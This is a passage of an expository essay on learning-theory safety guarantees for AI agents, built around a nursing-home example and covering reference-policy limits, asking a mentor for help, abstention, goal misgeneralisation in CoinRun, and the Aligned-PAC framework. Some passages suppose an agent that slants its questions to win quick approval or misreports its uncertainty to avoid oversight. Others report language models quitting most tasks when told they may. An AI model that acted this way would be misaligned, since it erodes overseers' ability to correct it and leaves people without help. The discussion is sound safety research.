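If the safe policy gives an action zero probability, multiplying by β still gives zero. A language model used as the safe policy gives almost every text some tiny probability, so a completely new plan is not strictly forbidden. But if that probability is one in a trillion, a β of 100 raises the limit only to one in ten billion.

The restriction is less severe for ideas that are merely rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the staff's care plans contains an excellent idea. With a β of 100, the agent can use it in up to 1% of cases. To use it half the time, the agent would need a β of 5,000, which would also raise the guaranteed limit on unrecognised harm to 5,000 times the safe policy's level.

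An agent can move further from the original policy in stages if engineers use each round's policy as the reference for the next. If each round allows a tenfold increase, five rounds could turn an action that staff take once in a million decisions into one that the agent takes in up to 10% of them. This seems a sensible way to explore when harm shows up between rounds. If harm appears only years later, the agent could be taking some actions up to 100,000 times as often as under the original policy before anyone can correct it.

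The limit preserves bad habits as well as good ones. If staff routinely restrain confused residents, the safe policy will rarely do anything else. An agent that recognised the practice as wrong could abandon it only as far as the limit allowed.

The limit is probably acceptable for most nursing-home decisions, because much of the possible improvement would come from doing more often what the best staff already do sometimes. It is too strict for a system meant to find treatments or moral arguments that nobody has considered, since it rules out nearly everything people want from such a system. The system could still describe its ideas to the staff without acting on them, but the guarantee would not cover what happened if the staff carried one out.

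## Learning from a mentor without a fixed distribution

An agent could keep learning while it works, with a mentor to supply the right answers. Jessica Taylor considered this in her 2015 essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a reply to "Magical Categories". Her essay compares two kinds of learning that don't need a fixed distribution of cases.

In online learning, the learner receives one case at a time, answers it, and then sees the right answer. An adversary may choose the cases. Under a typical bound, the learner makes at most k√T more mistakes over T cases than the best single rule in its hypothesis class H. For the class of all 1,000-bit programs, k is about 37 with a standard algorithm. The learner could then make up to 37,000 extra mistakes in a million cases, or 3.7%. In 100 million cases, the limit falls to 0.37%.

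The limit is much lower if H contains a perfect rule. The learner keeps every rule that has been right so far and answers by majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. Starting from 2^1000 rules, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs.

But the vote can be wrong only when the remaining rules give different answers, which is most likely in cases unlike the earlier ones. The mistakes therefore tend to occur in unfamiliar decisions, and one of those decisions may be pivotal.

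An active learner tries to find these disagreements in advance. It looks for a case that half of the remaining rules classify as acceptable and half as unacceptable, and asks a person which is correct. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining rules, so log₂|H| questions identify the right one. For the 1,000-bit programs, that is 1,000 questions, and the resulting rule is right about every case, including those no one has met yet. If each answer eliminates only a tenth of the remaining rules, the learner needs about 6,600 questions, which is still feasible.

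In some classes, no question can eliminate half the rules. Suppose H contains one base rule and, for each of a million descriptions, a rule that agrees with the base rule everywhere except on that description. If the base rule is right, each answer eliminates only one rival, so the learner needs a million questions to identify it. Twenty questions would be enough if each one halved the number of remaining rules.

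The class of 1,000-bit programs has the same problem. A description of twenty words from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about 200 bits, so a program can hold a moderately short base rule plus an exception for any one of 10^60 descriptions. Taylor suggests that a learner might prefer the base rule because it is shorter, but doesn't know whether this works. Such a preference would bring back inductive bias, and it could mislead the learner because moral rules do have exceptions.

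Even if the agent had a perfect rule for descriptions, it would still have to describe its own plans. Taylor points out that people may not be able to understand the agent's internal model of the world, and nobody knows how to summarise such a model in words.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions has an error rate of 0.1%, and that rate keeps falling if it makes no more mistakes. This is excellent by the usual standard of online learning. But if each mistake independently has a 1% chance of killing somebody, the chance of at least one death is 99.996%.

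Most learning algorithms with guarantees essentially try everything and keep what works. This is reasonable in a game that restarts after every loss. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows how it fails when mistakes can't be undone, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't reverse that choice.

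Some definitions of success hide this failure because they compare the agent with the best possible behaviour from its current state. In Hell every action is equally bad, so an agent there counts as behaving optimally.

An agent cannot solve this problem by collecting more experience of its own, because it would have to cause the catastrophe to learn which action is dangerous. It has to get that information from another source, such as a person who already knows.

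### Asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and if it asks, the mentor shows it the action the mentor would take.

The payoff of a decision is the probability that it causes no catastrophe (irreparable harm). The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is the probability of getting through all T decisions without a catastrophe.

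Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor would get through safely with a probability of 99% and the agent with 96%, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life we observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

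To use those answers in new cases, the agent needs an assumption called local generalisation. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in case x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a in that case. For any two cases x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the cases and L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.01, copying the mentor's action from the other case changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point.

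This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even with a mentor who never causes one. In their construction, each case is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose we divide this range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges, but in the middle it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section.

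An agent that faces a million such decisions and asks its mentor about 1,000 of them has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. About half of its guesses, some 450,000, are wrong. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

The result holds even without distribution shift, when the cases are i.i.d. and the agent knows in advance which ones will come up. The mentor's policy is still too irregular to learn from a few answers.

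Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn online if no mistake were catastrophic. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some rule in the class is perfect. For the 1,000-bit programs, this dimension is at most 1,000. But it is infinite even when the mentor is a surgeon who simply operates whenever the risk is below some cut-off, because an adversary can always choose a next case whose risk is between the highest approved so far and the lowest refused.

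For such mentors, a finite VC dimension is enough if the cases are also "smooth", meaning that at every step, no kind of case is more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be if all possible cases were equally likely. The distribution can change at every step, even in response to what the agent does, but it cannot concentrate on a few precise cases. This condition resembles the likelihood-ratio limit in importance weighting, but it allows new kinds of case because it compares the distribution with a uniform distribution over all possible cases instead of with the training distribution.

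The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might have. For each new case, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action under that policy. If the mentor has ever chosen that action in a similar case, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do. It also asks at random now and then, and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the answers.

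The weights limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the similarity check limits how much harm each difference can do. For instance, if each of 200 mistakes raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.005 percentage points, together they raise it by at most one percentage point. Under both assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the rate of asking both approach zero.

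The regret and the rate of asking may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each case, and we ignore constants and logarithms, then after T decisions the bound on the regret is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the rate of asking to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Reducing the second bound tenfold takes a million times as many decisions when n = 1, and 10^42 times as many when n = 10. If the homes described their cases by the 768 numbers that some small language models use, even halving that bound would take more than 10^900 times as many decisions. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might become independent much sooner. The theorem shows that safety and growing independence are compatible, but the homes could not use it to plan staffing.

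*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet next. Few guarantees cover such agents. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the comparison includes losses caused by the agent's earlier mistakes. The average shortfall per step still approaches zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

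### Which cases count as similar

Local generalisation depends on the measure of distance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* defends it using the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description would represent the two spots as dissimilar. The agent needs only a way to tell how far a new case is from its nearest precedent, not the whole description.

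This defence is reasonable for X-rays, where doctors can find out which spots become cancers. For moral cases, it comes close to assuming the answer. Two cases are similar here if what is safe in one is nearly as safe in the other. An agent that could already judge this about an unprecedented case would have little need for a mentor.

A more common problem is that a description leaves out relevant facts. If the nursing-home entry about Dad being at work doesn't mention the dementia, it has the same words as the forum entry. The distance between them is then zero, so the agent copies the old answer without asking the mentor.

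The assumption is weaker than it may look because it concerns the payoffs rather than the mentor's choices. A mentor may choose differently in two nearly identical cases as long as both actions are about equally safe in each.

### Declining to act

A mentor may not always be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can only follow a policy it has already learned or do nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, and the agent never finds out what would have happened if it had followed the policy. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each case is from the familiar ones, and it assumes that rewards change gradually with distance.

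The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar cases at a distance equal to the natural logarithm of T, the number of decisions. For a million decisions, that distance is about 14 units. The agent never acts on cases beyond the boundary. It divides the cases inside into small groups and acts in each group until the results show that acting there does harm. It will make mistakes inside the boundary, but the gradual change in rewards limits how bad they can be.

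Liaw and Plaut also prove that this kind of caution has an unavoidable downside. Suppose an agent faces T decisions, and every case is at distance T from the familiar ones. Acting might gain 1 each time, or it might lose about L·T, where L is how fast rewards can fall with distance. An agent that acts even once risks losing about L times the most it could gain over all T decisions, while an agent that never acts may miss all of those gains. With a million decisions and an L of 1, either agent can lose or miss out on about a million in reward.

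The positive result requires i.i.d. cases, so the agent again depends on a fixed distribution, although that distribution may include very strange cases. The agent's average shortfall approaches zero because cases beyond the boundary become rare as the boundary expands. Whether a loss is catastrophic also depends on T. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that later rewards can make up for any single loss in their setting if T is large enough, but no later reward makes up for a resident's death.

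Doing nothing is not always safe in a nursing home. If a resident has stopped breathing, an agent that declines to decide has in effect chosen not to help. People have long disagreed about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and giving inaction a reward of 0 assumes an answer.

### Noticing that the goal is unclear

An agent has to notice that something is unfamiliar before it can respond by asking for help or doing nothing. Researchers have tested this kind of detection on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills out-of-distribution but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish this from failures in which the agent loses its skills, for example because a change of contrast corrupts what it sees.

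Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past gaps, walls and monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right. The trained agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumps over it and runs skilfully to the right-hand wall. Getting the coin and reaching the wall required the same behaviour in training, so the rewards did not distinguish the intended goal from the other. In a similar test called Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Maze's designers could confine the cheese to an area around the top-right corner, so that an agent might learn to seek the corner.

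Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the CoinRun agent ask an expert for help whenever it seemed uncertain. The expert was another agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Asking improved the results, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall, and seldom when it met the misplaced coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent's choice of action looked uncertain, and about as well as using a leading anomaly detector.

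A further experiment by Trinh and colleagues suggests why. They trained two helpers on the test levels themselves to decide when the expert should take over. A helper that saw the game's picture called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A helper that saw only the agent's internal representation called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. This second helper had learned to call near ledges instead. The agent's internal representation apparently did not include the coin. The agent could do well in training without detecting the coin, so nothing in training required it to represent the coin.

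A moral classifier could have the same blind spot. If everyone in the training cases was able to consent, training does not reward the network for representing consent, and the network may treat a case without consent as ordinary.

Benjamin Plaut, who worked on several of these studies, describes a larger follow-up in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. In CoinRun, the more elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than tossing a coin at the start of each level to decide whether to ask for help. The two best methods were to ask whenever even the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and to ask with a small fixed probability at every step, whatever the agent saw. The second method also beat the detectors in Maze.

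The rule works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing until time runs out. With a 0.5% chance of asking at each step, an agent that finishes after 100 steps has a 39% chance of having asked, while one still playing after 500 steps has a 92% chance. Similarly, a person might ask for help after working on a problem for longer than expected.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a related signal in robots. It estimates a robot's progress on its task from the internal state of the model controlling it, and treats a stall as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. On kinds of disturbance that no detector had trained on, this method scored 0.960 for whole episodes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it beat detectors trained on examples of other disturbances. On entirely new tasks, a detector that needed such examples had the best score, 0.935.

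Both signals depend on the agent getting stuck. Plaut notes that the time-based rule works in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no harm, and suggests a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the character. In a nursing home, an agent that has learned to maximise doses would progress smoothly by hiding medicine in food and would finish early.

### Telling language models that they may quit

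Language models represent a lot about consent and harm, so it might be enough to tell them when to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' instructions were well-meant but left out something important. In one example, a user asks an agent to give "Alice Smith" access for a delivery without making clear which Alice Smith they mean.

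One prompt told the models that they could quit. A stricter prompt said that they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored every run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. The stricter prompt raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The prompt that allowed quitting without requiring it raised safety by 0.17.

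The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stricter prompt, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, never quit and became no safer. All these models are now old, and current ones may respond differently.

Claude 4 Sonnet quit most of its tasks and remained as helpful as before, probably because it would have failed many of them anyway. Without the prompt, it had scored only 1.05 for helpfulness. The researchers also chose tasks with hidden risks, and quitting could reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work. Plaut adds that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being allowed to quit from the effect of a general reminder about safety.

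For the nursing homes, the prompt takes little effort to add and is worth trying. It can help when the model detects that something is missing, but not when the model confidently misjudges a new moral question, because nothing would trigger it to quit.

### What the mentor knows

The mentor theorems compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent can have zero regret and still do terrible things if the mentor would have done them too.

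Human moral judgement also comes from experience with a limited range of cases, and no theorem guarantees that it extends correctly to others. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, but by the late 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. An agent that had learned from the earlier doctors with zero regret would have hidden the diagnosis.

People may also disagree. The proofs require a mentor with one fixed policy, but the day nurse and the night nurse might answer the same question differently. The homes could make a committee the mentor, but a committee takes time and the theorem assumes an immediate answer. People need the most time to think about new moral questions, and the courts took years to decide whether Terri Schiavo's feeding tube should be removed.

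The agent may influence the answers as well, because it decides what to ask about and how to describe the case. The algorithm in the theorem has no incentive to slant its questions, but an agent trained to ask rarely and finish its tasks might learn which descriptions get quick approval. The proof also requires the mentor's policy to be independent of the agent, but the staff, like the panel, may come to share the agent's views. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking, and intends the approach as part of training rather than a way to catch such an agent after release.

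A guarantee relative to human judgement is still useful, because the homes already trust their staff with these decisions and an agent with little regret would add little to the risk they already accept. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the agent. That seems right, and the homes can check whether they have such a mentor before they buy anything.

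The guarantee also doesn't require anyone to define a catastrophe. Because the algorithm isn't given the payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Two people who disagree about whether deceiving a resident is an irreparable wrong can both rely on the guarantee, provided they both trust the mentor.

The mentor may not need to be wise, either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a theorem by Kosoy (2019), in which the agent eventually does as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world, which is unrealistic for moral decisions, but it suggests that a mentor can help without knowing which action is best. For example, a nurse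 who has never heard of software that speaks in a dead mother's voice may not know whether using it is right, but can still tell the agent to leave it off until the family has talked about it.

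## Aligned-PAC and treating moral requirements as a sample

A mentor answers one case at a time. The nursing homes could instead list requirements, such as "do not mislead residents" and "do not treat people without their consent", and test their system on each. No such list is complete, so they would also want to know whether a system that meets the listed requirements will meet unlisted ones.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (October 2026) use learning theory to ask when a system's success on its training requirements extends to requirements it has not encountered. They call their framework Aligned-PAC, after the PAC bound on a learned rule's error.

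### Requirements with their own cases

The main example is a self-driving car. "Drive safely and comfortably" is hard to write as a loss function, so engineers might train a network to imitate human drivers. But many people roll slowly through stop signs, and a network that imitates them well will do the same.

Rare hazards cause a worse problem. Suppose one situation in 10,000 contains a hazard, which human drivers avoid. Model A gives avoiding it a probability of only 50%, while model B always avoids it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what the human did. A's loss is therefore 0.69 on each hazard, but hazards add only 0.00007 to its average loss over all driving. If A's loss on ordinary roads is just 0.001 lower than B's, because A is slightly better at predicting how people drift left or right in a wide lane, then A has the better average loss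 even though it is far more dangerous.

Engineers often deal with this by measuring several things separately, and Aligned-PAC formalizes that practice. A requirement, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a proxy, has three parts: a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of cases, and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. The hazard requirement could measure the probability of a collision in hazardous situations only, so it would not matter how rare those situations are on the road.

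The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The learner looks for the rule h that minimises

P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ),

where E[ℓ(h, x)] is the average loss of h on cases x from D, and P is the probability over requirements (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T. This is the chance that h violates a randomly drawn requirement. The general version replaces pass or fail with any function of the average loss and the threshold. If T always produces the same requirement and that function is simply the average loss, we are back to ordinary PAC learning.

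Both levels have precedents. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) gives each requirement its own loss and distribution, but the list of requirements is fixed. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), the learner uses a sample of related tasks, with examples of each, to find a set of rules that also suits new tasks "drawn from the same environment". In one experiment Baxter describes, a measure of distance learned from 400 Japanese characters helped a system learn 2,600 others. Baxter's learner still receives labelled examples of each new task, whereas a rule in Aligned-PAC has to satisfy new requirements without further training.

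### Honesty, consent and fairness

The nursing homes might start with three requirements for their moral classifier:

| Requirement | Cases | The loss is 1 if the classifier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A resident or relative asks a direct question | approves a misleading answer | 2% |
| Consent | Staff plan non-urgent treatment of somebody who has not consented | approves the treatment | 0.1% |
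| Fairness | Two descriptions differ only in the resident's wealth | gives them different verdicts | 1% |

The forum-trained classifier had an average error of only 1%, but if it approves all treatment without consent, its loss on the consent requirement is 100%. Unlike a single average, separate losses for each requirement prevent accuracy about weddings and rent from hiding this failure. Improving on honesty beyond the required threshold doesn't compensate for it either.

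The learner can still violate one requirement in order to meet others. With equal weights, a classifier that violates only consent scores 1/3, and one that slightly exceeds the other two thresholds scores 2/3, so minimizing the objective selects the first. Giving consent 60% of the weight would reverse this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the probabilities in T determine how much each requirement matters, so someone has to choose them on moral grounds.

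Each requirement is also an average over its own cases, so the classifier may approve every lie told to residents with dementia if such lies make up only 2% of the honesty cases. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) studies pointwise constraints, which apply to individual cases rather than their average. But its definition of learning from samples still guarantees only "probably approximately feasible" rules.

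### Testing a model on fresh requirements

For validation, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the model is trained and fixed. They score each requirement by its squared violation, which is zero if the average loss is within the threshold and otherwise the square of the excess. The "mis-alignment gap" is the mean squared violation over all of T minus the mean over the training requirements. If the training mean and the gap are both small, the mean over T is small too.

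The simple way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements from T and N from the training list, test the model on k new cases for each, and subtract one mean from the other. The estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N = 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 cases each. The old requirements need as many cases again, for a total of 70,120.

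The proof divides the permitted error between two sources. The random choice of requirements adds at most 0.025 to the error of each mean. Using only ten cases per requirement adds at most another 0.025, because squaring turns noise into apparent violations. For example, a model whose loss on a requirement exactly equals a threshold of 50% does not violate it, but the model's measured squared violation over ten yes-or-no cases averages 0.0125. Each mean can therefore be off by up to 0.05, and the two together by up to 0.1.

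As with any held-out test, the size of the network doesn't matter. But if the developers use the result to change the model, they need fresh requirements for the next test.

An ε of 0.1 still allows large violations. Even if the model violates no training requirement and the estimated gap is zero, the mean squared violation over T may still be 0.1. The model could then violate one requirement in ten completely, with a loss of 1 where the threshold is zero, or exceed every threshold by 31 percentage points, since 0.31² is just under 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million cases.

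*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey et al., 2022) treats whole populations, such as hospitals, as draws from one distribution. It minimises the error that a model stays within in a chosen share of those populations, rather than the mean error across them. If that share is 99%, a model that fails completely in one hospital in ten gets a very bad score, but a model that fails completely in one in a hundred can still get a good one.

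Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a better estimator, at least in theory. It checks most of the sampled requirements on a single case and progressively fewer of them on 2, 4, 8 or more cases, using the checks on more cases to correct the bias of the checks on fewer. The number of cases it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

The constants are large, however. At ε = 0.1, the formulas in the proof give about 4 million cases and more than a million fresh requirements. This method needs fewer cases in total than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015, and at this confidence it always needs about 300 times as many fresh requirements. The constants are probably looser than they need to be. Still, using more requirements to reduce the number of cases is a poor tradeoff for moral questions, because a new requirement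 is much harder to find than another case of an old one.

A third procedure needs far fewer cases. The developers accept the model only if it passes every requirement in a random sample. If they sample 60 requirements and test 35 cases for each (2,100 in all), a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 10 percentage points on over a tenth of T has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

This test can reject a good model. If every threshold is 5%, a model can make at most one mistake in each set of 35 cases. A model that errs on 2% of cases passes a given requirement about 85% of the time, but passes all 60 requirements only about once in 24,000 attempts. A margin of 10 points is also far too wide for a consent threshold of 0.1%. Narrowing it to one point takes 3,466 cases per requirement, or about 208,000 in total.

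### Where the requirements come from

Existing lists of requirements are short. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 205 testable tenets and OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, into 197. If T were the list of 205, 3,506 draws would pick each tenet about 17 times on average. Testing all 205 would be simpler and would show the developers how the model does on the list without generalising across requirements.

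Sampling is more useful when a source can keep producing new requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent that reads a description of the intended behaviour and proposes requirements, cases and thresholds. The guarantee then covers the requirements this agent would write, which may differ from the ones people care about.

### Combining models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training method called "proxy-boosting". Engineers start with equal weights on the training requirements and train a model to minimise the weighted average loss. They test it on fresh cases, increase the weights of the requirements it did badly on, and train another model. After many rounds, the finished system contains all the models and picks one at random each time somebody uses it.

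The guarantee rests on two assumptions. There must be a single rule that meets almost every requirement in T with some slack, meaning that its average loss is at least γ below each threshold. Training must also work for whatever weights come up, bringing the weighted loss to within ξ of the best possible, where ξ is less than γ. Writing ρ for γ − ξ and n for the number of training requirements,

32·ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ²

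rounds are enough for the system to meet all the training requirements with probability at least 1 − δ. With 205 requirements, a δ of 0.05 and a ρ of 0.1, that is 26,636 rounds, each of which trains a model.

Grave requirements make the slack very small. An average loss can't be negative, so a consent threshold of 0.1% limits γ, and therefore ρ, to 0.001. The formula then gives at least 266 million rounds.

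If requirements conflict, it may be impossible to meet all their thresholds. Suppose one requirement forbids misleading residents, another forbids distressing them, and in 10% of the cases both requirements cover, the only truthful answer is distressing. Any rule breaks at least one requirement in each of those cases. The two losses therefore add up to at least 10%, so no rule can meet a 4% threshold for both.

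The guarantee also applies to the average over the models. If one model in 1,000 always approves treatment without consent and the rest never do, the system meets the 0.1% threshold. The fairness requirement compares two verdicts from the same model, so the system could meet it and still treat identical residents differently if it happens to pick different models for them.

### Whether success carries over

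Proxy-boosting guarantees success only on the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the main question they leave open is how many training requirements would ensure success on unseen ones.

They note that simple bounds exist for a finite class of rules if we know exactly each rule's average loss on every sampled requirement. The argument behind the PAC bound then works with requirements in place of cases. A rule that violates more than 10% of T satisfies all n random requirements with probability below 0.9^n. For the class of 1,000-bit programs, 6,962 training requirements give 95% confidence that every rule satisfying them all violates at most 10% of T. Large neural networks belong to much larger classes, so this bound is no more practical for them than the original.

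In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. They used two methods to train four language models on 49 of these values, one value at a time. They tested every trained model on all 66 values, in scenarios where two values recommend different actions.

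Training usually moved a model towards the chosen value, but it also strengthened or weakened its adherence to other values. In one set of experiments with Qwen-3-8B, the average shift was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on the others, ignoring direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the worst result, −0.79, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another. Some losses are unsurprising, because the scenarios set the values against each other. Even so, a developer can't assume that meeting one more requirement will help with the rest, or even leave them unchanged.

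These effects are also hard to predict from reading the list. The similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with the effect that training on one had on the other. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The pattern of effects was fairly consistent across models and training methods, so better predictions may be possible.

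### Requirements nobody could have written

Aligned-PAC moves the i.i.d. assumption from cases to requirements. A new requirement must be an independent draw from T, and its cases must come from a fixed distribution specific to that requirement. The two-labellings argument also applies to requirements. If two sets of moral requirements agree on everything T can produce and conflict elsewhere, a sample from T looks the same under both.

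Suppose somebody in 1995 had built a generator of moral requirements from everything people had written about ethics. It could have produced thousands of requirements about lying and consent, but almost certainly not "do not let software speak in a dead woman's voice to a son who thinks she is alive". If such new requirements make up 15% of those people hold today, and the rest are distributed as before, a 1995 guarantee of at most 10% violations becomes a guarantee of at most 23.5% now, since every new requirement might be violated. Nobody in 1995 could have known the 15% figure. Eastwood and colleagues likewise accept that generalising to arbitrary new populations is impossible, and assume instead that the shifts seen in training indicate which shifts are probable later.

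A broad list of requirements is still useful because its author can deliberately separate considerations that usually occur together. One requirement might cover patients who breathe but will never wake, and another comforting lies that nobody will discover. Training on both can help a model learn distinctions that everyday cases seldom require.

Developers could also hold out a whole family of requirements, such as those about consent, and test the model on it. The theorem would not apply, because a family chosen by hand is not a random sample from T, but the test would be closer to the situation they are worried about.

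Some well-known requirements are missing. Liu and colleagues excluded values concerning extreme risks, such as not posing an existential threat to humanity, because language models refused to write the violating responses that the experiment needed. A generator that also refused such requests would leave the most serious requirements out of T, and a validation test on T would not reveal the omission.

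An agent's actions can make both the sampled cases and the sampled requirements out of date. If residents refuse meals because the agent hides medicine in them, the consent requirement applies to new cases, and relatives may demand a rule about food that nobody had thought necessary. The homes would then need a new test, even if Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right that the learner is not to blame.

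Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede many of these limits. They write that the framework "does not solve alignment in full" and that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen T. They warn that a long list of near-duplicates may leave out important parts of a task, and that a generator may miss the same things the learner misses. They add that their theorems assume a fixed distribution, so a generator that adapts to the learner would need a different analysis.

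The Aligned-PAC paper presents the choice of T mainly as a problem of representing what people already intend. Its open problems do not cover requirements that people come to hold only after the world has changed, and even a perfect description of present intentions would not include them.
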